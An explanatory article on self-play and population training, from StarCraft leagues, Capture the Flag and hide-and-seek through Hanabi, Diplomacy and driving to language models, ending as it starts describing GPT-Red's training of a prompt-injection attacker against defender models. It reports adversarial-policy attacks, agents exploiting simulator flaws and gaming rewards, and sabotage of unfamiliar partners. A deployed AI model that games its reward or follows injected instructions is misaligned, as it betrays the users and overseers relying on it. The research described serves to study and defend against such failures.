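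The population therefore has to be at least as large as the layer it is in, or as the widest layer if it is still below that. Nobody can calculate the required size for StarCraft II, because that would require examining every possible game, and a computer that could do that could solve the game. Even tic-tac-toe has around $10^{567}$ distinct strategies.

There is some evidence that the theory applies to people's strategies as well as programs'. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analyzed over a billion online games between people. Cycles were most common at ratings of around 1300–1700, where most players are, and became rarer towards the top. In their simulated training, performance jumped once the population was large enough.

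The number of agents in a league therefore matters less than the number of different strategies they cover. TStarBot-X's league ended with 583 saved agents and AlphaStar's with almost 900, but many were successive versions of the same agent. Tencent's first small league started from a weaker network than AlphaStar's, so it probably needed to cover more strategies, but it had fewer resources to find them.

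### Variety is not the same as strangeness

None of these studies measured how closely the agents' play resembled people's. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out that researchers don't agree on how to define diversity, and distinguishes differences in what agents do from differences in how well they do against various opponents. Measures of both compare agents with each other, so a population could score highly on either whether all of its members played like people or none did.

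Much of the added variety in the Tencent leagues came from people, through the six sets of replays and the 193 build orders. The main agents may therefore have adapted more to human strategies, so a more diverse league could make play less strange. Garnelo and colleagues' experiment would be a good place to test this, because its agents began by imitating human replays. The KL divergence between each trained agent's choices and the imitation network's would show which choice of opponents had taken the agents furthest from human play.

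## Capture the Flag, hide-and-seek and simulated wrestling: training many agents together

The designers of the StarCraft II leagues chose in advance how each agent would learn and what it would be rewarded for. In population-based training (PBT), competition among the agents determines some of those choices. DeepMind used PBT to train agents to play the video game Capture the Flag, and they developed some recognisably human habits without seeing any human games. OpenAI trained its hide-and-seek agents without such a population, and they became known for riding around on boxes.

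### How population-based training works

Before training a neural network, researchers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each batch of experience. They often train many networks with different settings and keep the best one. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, instead let the networks share their progress during a single run. Each member of the population repeats four steps:

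1. It trains for a while with its own settings.
2. It measures its recent performance.
3. Once it has trained long enough since its last change, it compares itself with the others. In one version, a member in the bottom 20% copies the network and settings of a random member of the top 20%.
4. After copying, it multiplies each setting by either 0.8 or 1.2 and goes back to training.

A copied learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012. Over many rounds, useful changes spread, and the settings can follow a schedule that nobody designed. In several experiments, the learning rate fell as training went on.

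The members of a population don't have to play each other, and Jaderberg and colleagues also used PBT for single-player Atari games and English-to-German translation. Fictitious self-play and leagues determine which opponents an agent meets, while PBT determines which learners survive and how they learn. PBT overwrites a beaten agent that a league would keep because it may still be a useful opponent.

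This copying can reduce variety. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable and sometimes poorer results, because the method is greedy and a small population can get stuck. Populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent improvement.

### Thirty agents playing Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, each team tries to take the flag from the other team's base and bring it back to its own. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

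In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play a version of Capture the Flag based on Quake III Arena. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens, and the map changed from game to game. Each agent played about 450,000 games in teams of two.

For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then drew three others from the population, favoring those of similar skill. If the first agent's estimated chance of beating another is $p$, the other agent's weight in the draw is proportional to

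$$e^{-(p-0.5)^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

An agent that the first would beat 90% of the time had only about an eighteenth of the weight of an equally skilled one. The system then split the four players into teams at random, so agents had to adapt to different teammates as well as different opponents.

The population also evolved its own rewards. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result gives little information about which of its 4,500 actions were good. The researchers gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. They decided which events were good or bad, but the sizes of the rewards started at random. When one agent copied another, it copied the table too and sometimes changed an entry by 20%. Agents copied winners, so reward tables that led to wins spread.

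Early in training, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later they reduced that reward and doubled both the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting the other team score. They also spent more time defending their base. The effects of the rewards are hard to separate from those of the training opponents, because results against those opponents shaped the rewards.

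In a test without opponents, two copies of an agent had to collect as many flags as possible on unfamiliar maps. The results give some idea of what each part of the system contributed.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population, with the same rewards | 14 |
| Population, with evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, with evolved rewards and a two-speed network | 37 |

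The two-speed network has one part that updates at every step and another that updates less often, which helps it remember and plan. In this test, the network made a bigger difference than replacing self-play with a population. That replacement changed two things at once, since the agents got more varied teammates and opponents and PBT began tuning their settings.

### Playing with and against people

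Forty people with experience of similar games played in a tournament with the agents. They could not talk to each other and did not know which players were agents. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their chance of winning was 5%.

Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses. The testers could talk to each other and played the same pair of frozen agents repeatedly. After 12 hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3% on maps that changed every game. But on one complicated map that stayed the same, they could win consistently after six hours. They worked out which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. The agents' habits were therefore easier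 to exploit when the map didn't change.

Some of the agents' advantage came from speed and accuracy. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and typically tried to tag a newly visible opponent in about half the time people took. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment with agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them, and the testers won 30%.

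In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. Practice with different teammates may explain this, but participants may also have rated the agents highly just because they captured so many flags. The ban on talking probably made human teammates seem less cooperative than usual. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report ratings for agents trained by self-play, so the survey doesn't show that training in a population caused the high ratings.

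### Human habits without human games

The researchers compared playing styles by dividing games into two-second clips and using a program to sort the clips into 32 kinds of behavior. Several were familiar from human play, such as defending the home base, following teammates, and base camping, which means waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear.

The agents had no human games to copy, so these habits probably came from the structure of the game. A player who camps in the enemy base can take the flag as soon as it returns. But training against a population wasn't enough to produce base camping, which the researchers saw only in agents with the two-speed network.

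Following a teammate was one human habit that became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, as agents learned to divide the work. Jaderberg and colleagues compared the agents' mix of behaviors with people's at different stages of training. The closest match came after 200,000 games, soon after the agents' rating passed that of strong human players at around 180,000. So the agents played most like people when they were about as good as people, and less like them as they improved further.

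This is a coarse measure, since an agent could spend as much time defending as a person does and still defend oddly. It also misses differences that come from the interface. Only 0.5% of the agents' tags were at long range, compared with 17% of people's, possibly because the agents saw the game at a much lower resolution.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used a simpler training method, in which all the agents shared one network trained by self-play without PBT. The agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that they could move or lock in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward.

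The two sides went through six strategies. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the figure for the last one.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
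| 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the forts |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Seekers found a way around the locked ramps, which the researchers had expected to end the contest. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box and "surfed" across the arena. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and if an agent held on to the box underneath it, the box moved too.

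Packt Hub lists other tricks that OpenAI reported. Hiders exploited the way the simulator handled collisions to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running.

### Opponents or simulator?

The simulator and the opponents were both necessary for surfing to emerge as it did. The strange movement came from the simulator's physics, and the hiders made it worth learning by locking the ramps that seekers had used to climb into forts.

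Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the arena without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes around with no obvious purpose. This suggests that competition directed the hide-and-seek agents towards useful tricks, although the comparison changed the reward as well as removing the opponents.

The arena also affected how many stages the agents reached. With random walls, they reached all six even with one agent per team. Without walls, one-against-one training produced only two stages, and hiders used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts.

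The rules can also produce strange strategies, even when the physics has no flaw. In another version of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes.

These strategies were strange but effective, and a person with the same controls might learn them too. Baker and colleagues report no games against people, so nobody knows how long people would take to learn the strategies or whether they would find a better way to counter them.

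Even the agents' more human-looking behavior may not reflect humanlike understanding. When given the new task of building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had already built many forts in hide-and-seek learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch.

### Winning by falling over

Simulated wrestling and football test exploitability more directly. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) introduced several such games and found that the best choice of past opponents depended on the agent's body. Four-legged "ants" did best when they trained against versions of themselves from their whole history. For humanoids, versions from the more recent half worked best, perhaps because early humanoids could not stand up and were no challenge.

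In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze agents from these games and trained new opponents, or adversaries, to beat them. The frozen agents, or victims, had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

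In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The adversary, playing as the blocker, fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
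|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but almost never lost to the adversary. The adversary had been winning because its posture affected the runner's network. Blockers that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's success. Humanoids also fall over early in training, so the runner may have met fallen opponents then, but none that had learned which positions would make it play badly.

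The attack worked less well in other games. In sumo wrestling, an adversary that falls over loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It did much worse in the ant version, where it had fewer joints it could use to influence what the victim saw.

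Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against its adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. New adversaries beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, but they had to use a different method, lying on the ground and tripping it. Retraining may therefore have fixed the runner's confusion but left a more ordinary physical weakness.

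### Training victims against a population

Czempin and Gleave thought that the victims needed more varied opponents. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), they trained one main agent against several opponents, each of which trained to beat it. The opponents differed only in their random starting networks. They were closer to league exploiters than to the Capture the Flag agents, because they did not copy each other or evolve their settings.

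The researchers used two simple games and measured scores instead of win rates. In each setting they trained five victims for 25 million steps, then trained three new attackers against each victim for up to 50 million steps.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and try to hit each other with a beam of light. Attackers outscored self-play victims after fewer than 15 million steps on average. The researchers then tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the attackers longer, though results were noisy. With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as they did against self-play victims.

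Some self-play victims were already robust, however. Attackers' average scores against self-play victims fell after about 20 million steps, while attackers that kept training against population-trained victims eventually scored higher than those facing self-play victims. Judged only by scores after 50 million steps, self-play would have seemed the better defense. The researchers suspect that training attackers against self-play victims was unstable, in which case the late scores may be a poor measure of how robust those victims were. The more consistent benefit of population training was that its victims varied less in how well they resisted attack.

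The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the real target. The defender knows which one, and the aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. The standard attack failed in the original game, so Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other any of 50 signals that had no effect on the score. An ideal player would ignore these signals, but attackers playing the defender now scored almost twice as much against self-play aggressors as ordinary defenders did.

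Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this weakness. After 25 million steps, new attackers did no better than an ordinary opponent, and after 50 million they did only slightly better. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave no clear further benefit.

### The cost of a population

Every opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so a population of $n$ opponents needed $n + 1$ times as many training steps as the main agent alone. In Simple Push, two opponents tripled the number of steps. In Laser Tag, 80 opponents brought the total to about 2 billion, while the number of steps the attacker needed rose from less than 15 million to less than 30 million. The defender therefore added far more training than the attacker did. This could still be worthwhile if the defender can limit how often outsiders play against the agent.

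In the experiment, the population-trained agents received far more total computation than the self-play agents. Czempin and Gleave argue that extra self-play usually achieves little once an agent has stopped improving, but they did not test a self-play agent with the same total computation.

Choosing training games more carefully might take less computation. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, a method that keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of arenas in which the learner does badly against it. It then trains the learner on the most difficult combinations. The combination matters because an opponent that is easy to beat in one arena may be difficult in another, as the game testers' success on a fixed Capture the Flag map suggests.

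### From simulated wrestlers to stronger agents

The agents in these robustness tests were much less skilled than the best game-playing programs, so their failures alone could mean only that they needed more training. The attacks on KataGo later showed that a superhuman program can have a similar weakness. But KataGo's adversary surrounds and captures stones, while the blocker on the ground usually does nothing to stop the runner. Hiding the blocker from the runner protected the runner, but a Go program has to see its opponent's stones to play.

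Small agents are still useful because researchers can train many of them. Czempin and Gleave could compare 15 attackers per setting and see how much self-play victims varied. A comparable experiment with Go programs would take far more compute, and if researchers tested only one program, its robustness or fragility could be luck.

But small games can't show how many opponents a stronger agent would need. Two were enough in Simple Push, while 80 did not make Laser Tag agents secure. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many situations can arise. KataGo's trouble with successive versions of the ring attack is some reason to doubt this, since they were all one broad strategy.

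## Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving: when strange play breaks cooperation

A strange move that confuses the other player can help in a competitive game, but the confusion hurts both players if they are partners.

### Why the zero-sum guarantee fails

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. But when players have to cooperate, how well a strategy does depends on how well it fits the partner's. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) treats a convention as a choice of one equilibrium among several, such as driving on the left or on the right.

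Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. One player, the speaker, sees where it is and lights a red or a blue lamp. The other, the listener, sees only the lamp and opens a box. Each player gets the following number of points:

| | Listener takes red to mean left | Listener takes red to mean right |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses red for left | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker uses red for right | 0 | 1 |

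Blue always means the other box. Both matching conventions are equilibria, and self-play favors neither. An agent that has learned one of them gets 1 point in every game with a copy of itself but 0 with a partner who uses the other convention, which is worse than the 0.5 it would average by ignoring the lamp and guessing. More self-play can't fix this, because the agent already has a perfect score in training.

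*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs on a signalling game of about this size. Some runs settled on each convention, and agents from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate.

Larger games have more conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs in which a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 languages with one symbol per landmark. Speakers and listeners from different pairs could not communicate. In a traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid and lost points for collisions. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right.

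A little information about the group an agent will join can solve the problem. In the traffic game, Lerer and Peysakhovich added 20 observed actions to the agent's training, which was enough to steer self-play to the right convention. Twenty actions are far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone, but the agent could learn to drive by self-play and needed the observations only to choose which side to drive on.

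### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards of five colors, each in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a shared token on a hint that points out all the cards of one color or number in a partner's hand. The game ends if the team plays three wrong cards. Hints are limited, so good partners give them extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

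In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. One agent used a certain color hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

The researchers' remedy, other-play, stops agents from relying on such arbitrary meanings. In each training game, the program shuffles the names of the colors separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabelings that leave the game unchanged, and $J$ is a pair's average score, other-play looks for the policy that maximizes

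$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy. A rule such as "red means discard" fails under most relabelings, so the agents must find rules that work whatever the colors are called.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and get a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that both strangers can single out.

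In Hanabi, other-play made separately trained agents much more compatible and barely reduced their performance with copies of themselves. The table includes a second change, which was training agents to predict whether their own hidden cards were playable.

| Training | Score with a copy | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
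| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped at least as much as other-play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to use what hints literally say.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The sample was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so an agent that plays well with separately trained agents won't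 necessarily play well with people.

Other-play removes only the arbitrary choices that its designers have identified. One other-play agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", a private code that still works when the colors are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents also tend to hint a card's number to show that it is playable, and that the partner will often play it without knowing its color.

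People's conventions can be arbitrary too. In the lamp game, shuffling the colors makes the signal useless, so other-play could never average more than 0.5, even if everyone it met used red for left. To do better, an agent needs information about which conventions people use.

### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Anyone who controls 18 wins outright. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack or defense, even if the two belong to different players, and it is very hard to win without other players' support. In the no-press version players can't talk, so they propose alliances through their moves, for example by giving a neighbor unrequested support.

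If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squares. Players who finish with 17, 10 and 7 centers score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3% each.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier results from DORA, a program that some of the same researchers trained entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it did very well with copies of itself and poorly with other agents. Two agents that had trained separately and equally well could each perform very poorly among copies of the other, which is good evidence that incompatible conventions caused the problem rather than lack of skill.

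DORA's moves were also unlike people's. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that it predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave their units. A related agent that began with networks trained on human games, and then improved by self-play, predicted 37.8%, so this starting point was not enough to keep an agent close to human play.

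### piKL: a penalty for leaving human play

Jacob and colleagues introduced piKL, a search method that trades expected score against distance from human play. It starts with a network trained to imitate people, whose policy is $\tau_i$. Each player $i$ in the search then tries to maximize

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected score and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of its policy from the imitation network's. If action $a$ has an estimated value of $Q(a)$, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

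$$\tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much more an action must be worth before the agent will depart from human habits. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 1$ the agent chooses B about 11% of the time, with $\lambda = 0.1$ about 23%, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost always. With a very large $\lambda$ the agent plays like the imitation network, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores that network.

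In Diplomacy, the search considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. It repeatedly adjusts each player's choices in response to the others', subject to the penalty, and plays the average of the resulting policies. AlphaStar's designers used a similar penalty during training, mainly to help it explore and keep its strategies varied. Jacob and colleagues used theirs to make the agent's choices at each move resemble human play.

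For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues ran AlphaGo Zero's tree search with networks trained on human games. They needed no new algorithm because this search already acts like a KL penalty for departing from the network's initial move probabilities. The constant $c$ in the search formula sets the strength of that penalty, and they tried several values of it.

| Game | Accuracy at predicting human moves | Strength |
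|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | Rose from 53.2% to 54.3% | Won over 85% of games against the imitation network |
| Go, professionals | Rose from 57.8% to 58.5% | Won over 85% of games against the imitation network |
| Hanabi, $\lambda = 10$ | Stayed at about 64% | Score with a copy rose from 8.8 to 15.2 |
| Diplomacy, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Stayed about the same | Averaged 21.1% against six imitation networks |

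Search made Maia less accurate at predicting human moves in its designers' tests, but those tests used a standard engine's settings. Jacob and colleagues also saw accuracy fall, to 52.4%, when the penalty was too weak ($c = 0.5$). At a better setting, search helped most in predicting the moves of stronger players, perhaps because they plan further ahead.

In Hanabi, search without a penalty for departing from human play matched only 25% of human moves, and two copies of the agent scored 20.2 together. A moderate penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) raised the match to 56% and the score to 23.1. Both scores come from the agent playing with a copy of itself, so they don't show how well it would cooperate with people.

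In Diplomacy, a small penalty also made the agent stronger among humanlike players. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the agent averaged 52.7% against six imitation networks, while the same search without a penalty averaged 46.5%. This is probably because the penalty made the search's predictions of the other players' moves more realistic.

### Diplodocus and the tournament

People differ in how closely they follow common habits, so Bakhtin and colleagues replaced piKL's single $\lambda$ with a range of values and named the result DiL-piKL. Each time the search updates a player's choice, it draws that player's $\lambda$ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The agent chooses its own final move using the smallest value, so it models the others as playing somewhat like people while it mostly plays for its own score. On the first turn it uses larger values to make its openings more humanlike.

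The researchers used this search throughout self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. One version, Diplodocus-High, trained with $\lambda$ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and the other, Diplodocus-Low, with 0.0001 and 0.1. The imitation network used as the reference never changed. Agents without such a penalty moved away from human play during training, even if they had started from it. Diplodocus-High became much stronger and still predicted human moves well.

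Bakhtin and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the method converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The proof doesn't cover Diplomacy, which has seven players, so the evidence that the method works there comes from actual games. They tested four agents, for 50 games each, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The researchers paid participants by the hour, not by result, to discourage collusion.

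| Agent | How it used human data | Average score | Elo rank out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty in training and search | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty in training and search | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned a best response to the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The ranking includes everyone who played at least five games. The averages have standard errors of three or four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is more convincing. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it did about as well as a typical participant, but this is modest given that its method had reached superhuman strength with two players.

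Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most humanlike and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed on which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

One expert said that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and seemed not to account for vindictiveness. Another said that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Copies of DORA probably did not hold grudges as people do, so self-play would have given it little reason to learn to avoid making enemies.

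### Partners with different conventions

When human data is scarce, a designer can try to train an agent with many kinds of partner. Population training seemed promising in Capture the Flag, where people rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. But agents that train together are rewarded for adopting the same convention. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents, which averaged about 23.5 points when paired within their own population and 20 when paired with the other. The two populations used color hints differently and could play together mainly because they seldom gave such hints. The researchers judged both populations hard for people to play with.

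Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead train conventions one at a time and reward each for being incompatible with those before it. Their method, CoMeDi, trains convention $\pi_n$ to maximize

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with it. The first term rewards cooperation with a copy, and the second penalizes cooperation with $\pi^*$. This measure ignores trivial differences, such as two cooks who take different routes but divide the work in the same way.

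The last term prevents agents from cheating by sabotaging games with partners that aren't copies of themselves. A cook could begin each game by putting a plate somewhere odd, which a copy would know to pick up. If the plate stays there, the cook can tell that its partner is a stranger and stop working. Two conventions would then score badly together even if they cooked in the same way. CoMeDi therefore starts some games with a random mixture of moves from the two conventions, then switches without warning to play between copies and counts only the score from that point. A cook that stops working because the plate wasn't picked up now loses points, since its partner for the rest of the game is a copy.

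In a simple game about meeting on a beam, agents trained without this term stepped off the beam in 16% of games with the earlier convention, despite a large penalty for doing so. Agents trained with the term never stepped off.

Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on eight conventions for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals. They tested it with 25 people in a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen where partners easily block each other. Teams scored an average of 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with a version trained without protection against sabotage, and 2.08 with an ordinary self-play agent. People scored 3.25 with an expert human partner.

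The study also suggests that strange conventions were not self-play's main problem in this kitchen. Ordinary self-play had found the convention that 20 of the 25 participants followed most often, but none of them followed a single convention all the time. The self-play agent probably did badly because it couldn't cope when people departed from its convention, and training on other conventions made the new agent more flexible.

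### Driving: a partial counterexample

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, found that self-play without human data worked surprisingly well for driving, even though drivers have to cooperate with strangers all the time. They trained one network to control up to 150 road users at once in a simulator called Gigaflow, over a total of 1.6 billion km. Without further training, the network beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax driving benchmarks.

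On Waymax, which uses recorded traffic situations, the network had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of the collisions. It also scored 0.62 on a realism test for simulated road users, higher than several models trained on human driving.

These results are weaker evidence of cooperation with people than they may seem. The other cars in nuPlan and Waymax started from real situations but followed versions of a simple rule for keeping a safe distance. The network averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but in that test every other road user was a copy of it, with settings that put safety first. Like a Hanabi agent's score when playing with copies of itself, this figure doesn't show how well the network would do with human drivers.

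Several features of the task probably helped. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues rewarded agents for staying centered in their lane and aligned with it, and penalised them for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and accelerating too sharply. The reward therefore already included many human conventions. The lanes on the map also indicate which side to drive on, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents had no lanes and had to invent a convention. Gigaflow's agents trained on mirrored maps as well, so they could learn to follow whichever layout they were given.

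The agents also encountered partners with different driving styles, even though one network controlled them all. The simulator gave each agent its own random weights for the parts of the reward, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. An agent could not see the others' weights, so it had to be ready for all these styles.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with a simpler reward, given only for reaching their destination without crashing or leaving the road. Among replayed human drivers, these agents caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios, sometimes after squeezing through narrow gaps. Adding a KL penalty for diverging from a network trained on just 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%. But the agents left the road more often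 (1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%), so their overall success rate hardly changed. Replayed cars can't react, so this test captures only part of what cooperation requires. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but anchors self-play to a much larger model of human driving.

Nobody has shown which of Gigaflow's features mattered most. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained agents for 100 billion steps and found that more self-play did not close the gap between how well they drove among copies of themselves and among rule-based cars. It credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with closing it. But *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) also varied the reward between agents, and its agents fell short of Gigaflow's results on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, found ways to game the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Self-play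 could easily teach that last habit, because a car that pulls out in front of its own copy can learn to count on the copy to brake.

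## Language models trained against themselves and each other

A large language model begins self-play already behaving much more like a person than a Go program that starts with random moves. Its developers have first trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, so it can already explain a chess opening or discuss a bug in a program. AlphaStar's agents had a similar advantage because they began by imitating replays of human games.

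Reinforcement learning can still pull the model away from this starting point. Developers often limit the drift with a KL penalty like piKL's in Diplomacy, but measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, works like $\lambda$ in piKL.

Suppose the starting model would answer 1% of everyday questions in computer code, and a faulty reward gives those answers half a point more than ordinary ones. The trained model answers in code about 1.6% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and 60% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. So a penalty that is weak compared with the reward may barely restrain the model. The penalty also pulls the model toward its starting point, which may already differ from how people write.

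### GPT-Red: one attacker, many defenders

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow instructions it should ignore. It may sit in a web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI used self-play to train a model that finds such attacks, then used the attacks to make its public models more resistant. Each round of training has five steps:

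1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker. It also picks the one piece of outside material that the attacker may change.
2. The attacker tries out ideas on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if it broke the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the altered material. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.
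5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

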